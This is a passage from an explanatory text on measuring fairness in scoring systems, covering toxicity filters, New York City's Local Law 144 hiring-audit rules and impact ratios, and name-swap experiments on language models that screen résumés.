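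A filter with the same score distribution for each label in every group would have the opposite problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to an even mix of toxic and harmless comments. If Perspective were perfectly calibrated on that mix and treated all groups equally within each label, a score of 0.8 would mean a 26% chance of toxicity for comments overall, but 61% for those mentioning gay people.

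The conflict should matter less for toxicity filters than in criminal justice, because most people can tell that "I am a gay man" is harmless, while nobody can tell from a questionnaire whether a defendant will reoffend. A better filter could therefore reduce both kinds of gap, although truly ambiguous comments would still cause some conflict.

### The thresholds that moderators use

Borkan and colleagues preferred threshold-free measures because the choice of threshold can drastically change the result. But a website that deletes comments has to choose a threshold, and its users experience only the errors made at that threshold.

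Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services with more than five million queries. On a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective ranked the texts better than Amazon's service, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.79. But at the thresholds used, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 52%, because Perspective's threshold was too high for this kind of abuse. Achara and Chhabra found that moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could make a filter look either more or less fair.

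The company that sells a filter does not know which threshold each customer will choose, and some customers use the scores only to decide what moderators should read first. The five threshold-free measures are therefore useful for comparing versions of a filter, but a website also needs the error rates at its own threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each group may not help much. In Surana's ordinary model, the error rate for comments mentioning white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group, and separate thresholds reduced this gap only to 19.7 points. Some harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones, so no threshold could separate them. Sending uncertain cases to human moderators helped more. If moderators took the 30% of comments the model was least confident about, its overall error rate on the rest fell from 5.4% to 0.75%, but the gap for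 comments mentioning white people was still 11 points. The model had made many of the remaining errors with high confidence.

### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many websites are turning to language models that follow a written policy.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from each group's error. Every model's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, was above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often.

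The models' explanations suggest that they miss hate speech against women because they don't see it as an attack on a group. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but recognized versions about other groups, it described the hostility toward women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, yet cited group membership when the same words targeted another group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so this is weaker evidence than the errors themselves. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

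The gaps in false positives, by contrast, mostly disappeared when the wording was identical. They came largely from reclaimed slurs, which group members use among themselves without hostility. The full test included such slurs only for some groups. Comparing comments with the same label can therefore mislead if one group's harmless comments are harder to recognize than another's.

Swapping names avoids this problem. Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial services by replacing words for minorities with words for majority groups and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with the word "gay" had hate scores 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority word, while the difference for the broader label "LGBTQ+" was 0.05. But changing the group can change a sentence's meaning, so this method works best on short, simple sentences.

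### When the raters are wrong

Comparing scores among comments with the same label assumes that the labels are correct. As with any biased labels, if a filter reproduces its raters' mistakes, the comparison will not reveal them.

Raters often disagree about toxicity, and their backgrounds affect their judgments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, and their answers varied with their experience of harassment. In *NLPositionality* (2023), raters from racial minorities called one example hate speech, while white raters were unsure. Jigsaw did not document who labeled Perspective's training data, so Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure Perspective's disparities but not explain them.

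Reclaimed slurs make this especially difficult because the right label depends on who is writing. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labeled each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. The models' agreement with these labels was low overall, and near or below chance for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

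When another moderation model, ShieldGemma, was told that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts, but the lower scores for derogatory posts made real abuse easier to miss.

Borkan and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having many people rate each comment and by also testing on artificial sentences whose correct labels were obvious. As with essays, adding raters does not correct a prejudice that most raters share. Artificial sentences avoid that prejudice, but they are so simple that the filters did better on them than on real comments.

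## New York City's hiring audits: why the ratio of average scores was dropped

Comparing error rates requires labels, and employers have none for the applicants they turn away. New York City's Local Law 144 relies instead on comparisons that need only scores and group membership. The City Council passed the law in November 2021 to regulate software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. The first draft of the law's rules would have compared groups by average score, but the city replaced that calculation three months later.

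### What the law requires

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces the law.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* sets out the calculations. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

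The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Most people who read the audits use the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Some experts warned the city against relying on it. In comments collected on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* page, Fred Oswald of Rice University noted that selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the rule, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it despite being 19 percentage points apart. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing consultancy, told DCWP that a California commission chose 80% in 1971 as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

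### Three versions of the rule for scores

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the decision to the employer. The rule for these tools went through three versions:

| Version | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|
| September 2022 draft | Each group's average score |
| December 2022 revision | The share of each group scoring above the median of all applicants |
| April 2023 final rule | The same share, published with the number of applicants in each group |

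In the September draft, which JD Supra quotes, the impact ratio was a group's average score divided by the average of the highest-scoring group. The revision replaced the average with a "scoring rate":

scoring rate = P(S > median of all applicants | group)
impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / highest scoring rate of any group

This amounts to turning the scores into yes/no decisions that accept the top half of applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the law took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

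The city never fully explained why it dropped averages. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, which introduced the December revision, lists the new calculation among several changes prompted by public comments but gives no further reason. Holistic AI, a company that audits hiring tools, probably influenced the decision with its comment that an average is uninformative when there are outliers or when scores cluster around two separate values.

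A single outlier can reverse which group appears disadvantaged. Suppose nine of the ten people in one group score 10 and the tenth scores 200, while everyone in another group scores 20. The averages are 29 and 20, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.69, even though everyone in it outscores nine of the ten people in the first.

The final rule added the number of applicants after Brown (2023) asked for it in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, on behalf of the audit company BABL AI. Brown argued that readers need the number to judge how uncertain a ratio is. For instance, in the city's own example of a "culture fit" score, five of the eight Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.97. If only four had, the ratio would have been about 0.78. The final rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less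 than 2% of the data, but this group makes up nearly 5%.

### How the scale changes a ratio of averages

A ratio of averages also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose one group averages 10 points and another averages 20, for a ratio of 0.5. If the tool's vendor adds 80 points to every score, the averages become 90 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.9. The ranking of applicants has not changed, so an employer who interviews the ten highest scorers would still interview the same people.

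The table compares several measures under this change and when every score is doubled. It assumes two groups of equal size, each with bell-shaped scores and a standard deviation of 5.

| | Original scores | 80 points added | Scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 10 and 20 | 90 and 100 | 20 and 40 |
| Ratio of averages | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Standardized mean difference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
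| Impact ratio at the median | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The September draft took a method that works for selection rates and applied it to scores. A selection rate of zero means nobody was selected, so it makes sense to say one rate is half of another. Zero on a culture-fit scale has no such meaning, and a vendor can set the zero point anywhere.

Subtracting the average scores instead of dividing them gives a result that doesn't depend on where the scale starts, and dividing that difference by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the units. The impact ratio at the median is even more robust because it depends only on how applicants rank. For example, squaring every positive score would change both averages and the standard deviation, but the same people would still be above the median.

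The median works poorly when a tool gives only a few different scores. If more than half of applicants get five stars out of five, the median is five stars and nobody scores above it. Every group then has a scoring rate of zero, and the auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio.

### Why one cutoff is not enough

The median would be a sensible cutoff if employers usually accepted about half of their applicants. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, or about 29 per position. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds.

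Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 10, and their averages are 70 and 67.2. The ratio of averages is 0.96. The impact ratio depends on how many people the employer selects:

| Employer selects | Share of higher-scoring group | Share of lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 0.95 |
| Top 50% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
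| Top 5% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.56 |

An audit that uses the median score as the cutoff would put this tool exactly at the four-fifths threshold, but an employer who interviews only the top 5% would select members of the lower-scoring group at little more than half the other group's rate.

When one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, the cutoff can also determine which group is worse off. In an example adapted from *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), both groups have bell-shaped scores with a mean and median of 50, but the standard deviation is 5 in one group and 15 in the other.

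| Cutoff | Selected, narrow group | Selected, wide group | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 |

Both the September draft and the final rule would give an impact ratio of 1 for each group. But a cutoff of 40 disadvantages the wide group, and a cutoff of 60 excludes almost all of the narrow group. This could easily happen in practice, because a tool with less information about one group's members may score most of them close to the average, and few will then reach a high cutoff.

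### Ten models from a recruitment company

Filippi and colleagues tested the city's measures on a recruitment company's data, which covered 77,460 candidates whose sex and ethnicity were known. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and accepted those who scored above 50. The table gives the ratios for one model, predictor 3. The researchers proposed the measures in the last two rows.

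| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Two or more races | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Impact ratio at the median | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Impact ratio at the company's cutoff | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Average impact ratio over all cutoffs | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Share of cutoffs with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

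Every group is above four-fifths by the ratio of average scores. With the median score as the cutoff, Black candidates fall well below four-fifths. At the cutoff the company used, candidates of two or more races do too.

The researchers compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each of the ten models, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, using the median instead of the company's cutoff changed whether some group's ratio fell below 0.8. In three of these, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cutoff but not at the median, and in the fourth the median gave a false warning. The ratio of average scores was above 0.8 for every group in all four.

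Some of these disagreements are small. In one model, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cutoff, a trivial difference unless 0.8 is treated as a strict limit. The evidence against averages is stronger than that against the median, because the ratio of averages was the closest to 1 for almost every group below the top.

To calculate the two proposed measures, an auditor rejects the lowest-scoring 1% of candidates, then the lowest 2%, and so on, and works out the impact ratio each time. The first measure, AucDI, is the average of these ratios. The second, PfDI, is the share of them that are at least 0.8:

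AucDI = ∫ impact ratio(p) × weight(p) dp
PfDI = ∫ [1 if impact ratio(p) ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0] × weight(p) dp

Here p is the share of candidates the employer rejects. The weights add up to 1 and represent how likely each value of p is. Filippi and colleagues gave every value the same weight.

Equal weights can be misleading. In the example with averages of 70 and 67.2, AucDI is about 0.79 and PfDI is 0.50. The impact ratio for an employer who takes the top 5% is 0.56, but the average also counts cutoffs that accept nearly everyone, where the ratio has to be close to 1. Filippi and colleagues say that good weights would improve the measures considerably, and that an auditor who knows the actual cutoff should use it.

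All four researchers worked for Holistic AI, the company that had criticized averages in its comment to the city. An audit company stands to gain if the law requires more elaborate audits. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind their criticism of the city's measures, but their choice of new measures deserves more caution.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, by researchers at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, also combines every cutoff but uses differences instead of ratios. At each cutoff, they subtract one group's selection rate from the other's and ignore the sign. Then they average over the whole range of scores:

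average gap = (1 / range of scores) × ∫ |selection rate of A at s − selection rate of B at s| ds

They prove that this average gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores, divided by the range. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of points by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For the groups with standard deviations of 5 and 15, it is about 8 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap is then about 0.08, so selection rates differ by an average of about 8 percentage points across all cutoffs on the scale.

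The mean difference divided by the range cannot exceed this figure. The two are equal when the same group has the higher selection rate at every cutoff, apart from ties. When the group with the higher rate changes, as it does here at a score of 50, the mean difference is smaller because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The equality gaps used for toxicity filters have the same weakness, and taking the absolute value removes it.

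The average gap still depends on the scale, because stretching a range of scores gives more weight to the cutoffs within it. The researchers warn that a company could hide bias by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups differ least. They propose a second version that uses each person's score as a cutoff and weights everyone equally. Like the impact ratio at the median, it depends only on how people rank. In the same example, this version gives a gap of about 0.15. Most people score in the middle of the scale, so cutoffs near 0 or 100, where the groups hardly differ, now count for little.

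Ignoring the sign also hides which group is worse off, so the researchers split the total into the part that disadvantages each group. In this example, the total of 0.15 splits evenly. An auditor who published only the total would not show that one group loses at low cutoffs and the other at high ones.

When the data include outcome labels, the same calculation can compare people who had the same outcome. For COMPAS, the rank-based gap between Black and white defendants was 0.16 among those who did not reoffend and 0.15 among those who did, and Black defendants were worse off throughout. The gap in calibration was 0.03 and not statistically significant. These results match the earlier findings about COMPAS and don't depend on the cutoff between low and medium risk.

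### What an audit without labels cannot show

None of the measures in the city's rule can be used to distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one when groups of applicants are unequally qualified. Parity, an audit company, gave DCWP the example of an employer whose female applicants are all highly qualified and whose male applicants are not. An accurate tool would produce a very low impact ratio for men.

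Conversely, Parity pointed out that a tool that does not work at all can look fair because it guesses equally badly for everyone. In the worked example, the classifier with equal error rates has an impact ratio of 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule, while picking B's members by lottery gives a ratio of 1.00 and passes.

Residuals and error rates could distinguish these cases, but calculating either requires knowing which candidates would have succeeded. An employer can eventually rate the people it hires. As Chen explained to DCWP, it can therefore discover that a promising candidate became a poor employee, but not that a rejected candidate would have been a good one.

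With performance ratings of employees, an auditor could calculate residuals for the people hired and check whether those with the same score do equally well in each group. The auditor still couldn't calculate either error rate, because both also depend on how the rejected applicants would have done.

Using a hiring manager's decisions as labels does not solve the problem. Parity warned that a manager who works hard to recruit a diverse staff could cancel out the effects of a discriminatory tool, and that a prejudiced manager could make a fair tool look biased. Researchers can avoid needing labels by sending a tool applications that are identical except for the names, but the city's rule does not require this.

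### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, not sex alone.

Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the rule leaves such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing from the data and all of them belong to one group, that group's selection rate must lie between these limits:

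selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, the group selected at the highest rate has a rate of 50%, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. The published impact ratio is 0.80. If all 50 belonged to the first group, its true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this assumption to the ratios with enough information to check, 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

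Employers may also rely on audits that combine data from several companies. The combined figure may be a poor guide to any one company, especially if the companies use different cutoffs. Parity gave the example of a tool that is fair to nurses but discriminatory when used on engineers, a difference that a single overall ratio could hide.

The rule allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does.

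Few employers publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. One reason is that the rule covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. The New York Civil Liberties Union told DCWP that an employer could escape the law by using two tools and weighting them equally. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp predicted that employers would describe any algorithm as one part of a broader assessment. Employers decide for themselves whether the definition applies, so a missing audit does not prove a company has broken the law.

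Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they published their study in 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. In an audit released that December, the New York State Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The law requires employers to publish their impact ratios but does not require them to change a tool with a low ratio.

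## Résumé scoring by language models: average gaps between identical applicants

New York's audits compare real applicants, so a low impact ratio may reflect either a biased tool or a difference in qualifications. Experimenters can remove this ambiguity by inventing the applicants. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run the same kind of test, called a correspondence experiment, on language models that screen résumés.

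### Why identical résumés simplify the measures

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the same résumé twice, once under a distinctively white name and once under a distinctively Black one. The label might be whether this person would do the job well. Nobody knows the answer, but it is the same for both versions, so the base-rate gap is zero. The identity that links the measures becomes:

mean difference + residual difference = 0

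If the white-named versions average 0.62 and the Black-named versions 0.60, the mean difference is +0.02 and the residual difference is −0.02. The two measures no longer conflict, because removing one gap removes the other. The experimenter can also calculate the residual difference without labels, which is impossible with real applicants. Since only the name differs, the name must have caused the gap.

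Each group's mean residual remains unknown. If 70% of these applicants would succeed, the model underpredicts both groups, and if 50% would, it overpredicts both. Adding a version of the résumé with no name can at least reveal a shift that affects all the names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with Black, Hispanic and white names than with no name. Such shifts, which a comparison between groups can miss, would matter if an employer hid the names of some applicants but not others.

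### Score gaps of less than half a point

In one of the largest experiments, reported in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues collected 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly recombined the work histories, education and skills into about 361,000 invented résumés, gave each one a name, and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. Each résumé has only one name, so the groups are equally qualified on average rather than matched pair by pair. In a sample this large, that is enough to compare their average scores.

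| | Score, relative to white men | Chance of scoring at least 80, relative to white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

The researchers turned scores into chances of being hired by assuming that an employer accepts everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants. They then estimated how much more or less often each group reached that cutoff than white men with similar résumés.

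GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of −0.30 could mean that 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. This helps explain how such a small average gap could change some applicants' prospects. By these figures, roughly 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would reach the cutoff, for an impact ratio of about 0.91, so the tool would pass the four-fifths rule.

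Black women scored 0.16 higher than white women, while Black men scored 0.30 lower than white men. Comparing applicants by race alone would have hidden most of this effect, because the overall gap between Black and white applicants was only −0.07.

An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, to the version of the study they published in 2025. The estimated differences in hiring chances were about 1 to 3 percentage points. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

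### Fourteen models and the pairs they decided differently

Unlike randomized résumés, matched pairs show how often a name changes the decision about one applicant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

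Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and the table covers three of the models. For Llama and Gemma, the split between the first two columns can be calculated from the total number of pairs decided differently and the average gap.

| | Yes to the white name only | Yes to the Black name only | Pairs decided differently | Average gap, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
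| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |

The average gap counts only the net result:

average gap = (white only − Black only) / all pairs
share decided differently = (white only + Black only) / all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It selected only the white-named applicant for an interview in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, corresponds to the average gap of 2.12 points. Llama's average gap favors Black names, but it selected only the white-named applicant in 1,460 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Decisions favoring opposite groups cancel in the average, as misses and false alarms do in a mean residual.

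The usual significance test has the same blind spot. McNemar's test uses only the pairs decided differently and checks whether they lean one way:

χ² = (|white only − Black only| − 1)² / (white only + Black only)

For GPT-3.5-turbo this comes to about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If a model had instead favored each race in 3,000 pairs, the result would be almost zero, even though the two applicants would have received different answers in a quarter of all pairs.

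GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favored white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine gaps would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for sex favored women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

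Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and say it is consistent with changes in the training developers use to shape a model's behavior. The evidence for a general reversal is weak because they tested only one model from 2023. They also required one-word answers and switched off the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so an employer who lets a model reason first may get different results.

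Race may not explain every pair in which a model decided differently for the two applicants. A model might also give different answers for two white names, but this experiment compared names only across races. Separating the effect of race from other effects requires comparing names within a race and testing the same name more than once.

### Name effects without an average gap

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons for summaries of résumés, which a recruiter or another model might read instead of the original. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma) wrote nearly a million summaries. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of a summary stated facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant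 suited the job.

On average, the names made almost no difference. The largest gap between groups in how positive the wording was came to less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the fourth sentence sometimes changed greatly. In one case, the sentence Llama generated for a chief executive applicant included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. The two sentences scored 0.08 and 0.90, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a text presents someone as taking charge.

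To see whether such changes could affect hiring, the researchers had two models rate applicants' fit for a job from 1 to 10. The models read the résumé, the fourth sentence alone, or the full summary. Each case had 5,000 sets of eight versions that differed only in name. The results below are for summaries written by Gemma.

| Judge | Text | Average gap between highest and lowest of eight scores | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more | Pairs of names split by a cutoff of 6 |
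|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The last column counts split pairs, meaning pairs of names in which one version reaches the cutoff and the other doesn't. Eight names form 28 pairs, so if k versions reach the cutoff, the share of split pairs is k(8 − k)/28. If only one of the eight versions misses the cutoff, seven pairs are split, or 25%.

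When the judges read the résumés, the groups' scores differed significantly. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the groups' scores no longer differed significantly, but individual scores became much less stable. An auditor comparing only group averages would therefore have preferred the less stable method.

The full summaries were about as stable as the résumés, so the problem is smaller for an employer who passes on the facts along with the assessment. But it persisted in the tenth of sets where the fourth sentence varied most in how much it presented the applicant as taking charge. With the full summary, 15.2% of those sets had a gap of at least two points, compared with 7.2% with the résumé.

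Much of this variation is randomness, since the models did not always write the same summary twice even when the name stayed the same. The researchers called a change in the fourth sentence large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between two runs with the same name. Of the cases where swapping names caused a large change, 72% to 88% also changed that much when the name stayed the same. The split rates in the table include this randomness, which by itself tends to make the highest of eight scores exceed the lowest. Race still seems to play some part, because large changes were generally less common between two names of the same race than between names of different races.

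Based on this overlap, Nghiem and colleagues suggest that an employer run each résumé twice under the same name and send the unstable cases to a person. This check takes only one extra run per résumé and doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex.

### How the requested answer changes the result

The direction of a gap can depend on what the model is asked to produce. An and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and two other teams all tested GPT-3.5. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models rate applications for teaching jobs from 1 to 5 in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 working paper. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had models estimate what an applicant should earn in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

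| | Answer from GPT-3.5 | Sex that did better |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Men |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary | Men |

The experiments also used different jobs and names, and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5, so the type of answer may not be the whole explanation. An employer still cannot assume that a result from one hiring task holds for another.

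Keita and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five older models, each acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Men's versions got higher salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. These gaps may not be due to the name alone, because the versions also described the applicants differently. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the matching man was "technical" and a "technical lead".

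In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately from the descriptions:

total gap = effect of the name line + effect of the descriptions

The descriptions raised men's estimates in all eight combinations of model and role, and the name line raised them in four. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from wording in the descriptions that an employer might consider relevant to pay. If that wording is relevant, the two versions no longer describe equally qualified applicants, and the base-rate gap is not zero.

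Yes/no answers can also be too coarse to show an effect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on résumés for 14 jobs in India. When they removed three required qualifications, every model lowered its average score in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yet Nemotron-3-Ultra recommended the weaker applicant less often in only two jobs, MiniMax-M3 in five, GPT-OSS-120B in 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. For one software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still recommended the applicant every time. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change a model's yes/no answer, changing the name probably won't either, so a gap of zero in those answers is weak evidence that the model ignores names.

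Scores avoid this problem, but the employer must then choose a cutoff. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own yes/no answers was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so a score of 60 would correspond to a yes from MiniMax and a no from DeepSeek.

Roy and colleagues then varied the names and found no significant difference in scores between surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But individual scores could differ widely. GPT-OSS gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, which does not. Nemotron gave another résumé 78 under a protected-group surname and 55 under a different one. The researchers picked out these examples afterward, so they don't show how common such differences are. In a separate test with American names, Nemotron's scores differed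 significantly in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three models showed no significant differences.

Telling models to be fair has not reliably removed the gaps. GPT-3.5 still favored women and minority applicants after Gaebler and colleagues told it to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. In the salary experiment, giving models the role of a senior expert with fairness training widened the gap in some and narrowed it in others. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates.

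### What a name swap leaves out

Gaebler and colleagues began with 801 real applications to a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews, so their study both compares real applicants and measures the effect of swapping names.

They first calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications. If only a rating of 5 counted as a yes, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If 4 also counted, white applicants did better, and if 3 counted too, the groups were almost equal. The sample was too small for precise estimates.

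The researchers then made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to minority applicants than to white applicants. In the version published in 2025, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias may have caused these gaps, but they did not test this.

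A model could show no average gap in a name-swapping experiment and still discriminate. If software deletes every name before scoring, swapping names will have no effect, but the model may still penalize something more common in one group. Suppose it deducts 10 points from anyone who attended a historically Black college, and 20% of Black applicants and no white applicants did. Black applicants would lose two points on average, but two résumés that differ only in name would get the same score because both would list the same college.

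When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and models could still often infer an applicant's race and sex from what remained. An impact ratio therefore includes every cause of a disparity, fair or unfair, whereas a name swap isolates one possible cause.

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software also involves real applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

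### Equal averages with unequal errors

None of these experiments recorded how anyone performed in a job, so they cannot show whether a model's mistakes fall equally on each group. An average gap of zero does not settle this even for identical résumés, because a gap among those who would succeed can cancel an opposite gap among those who would fail. Suppose half of the applicants would succeed, and a model answers yes at these rates:

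| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed | 80% | 76% |
| Applicants who would fail | 20% | 24% |
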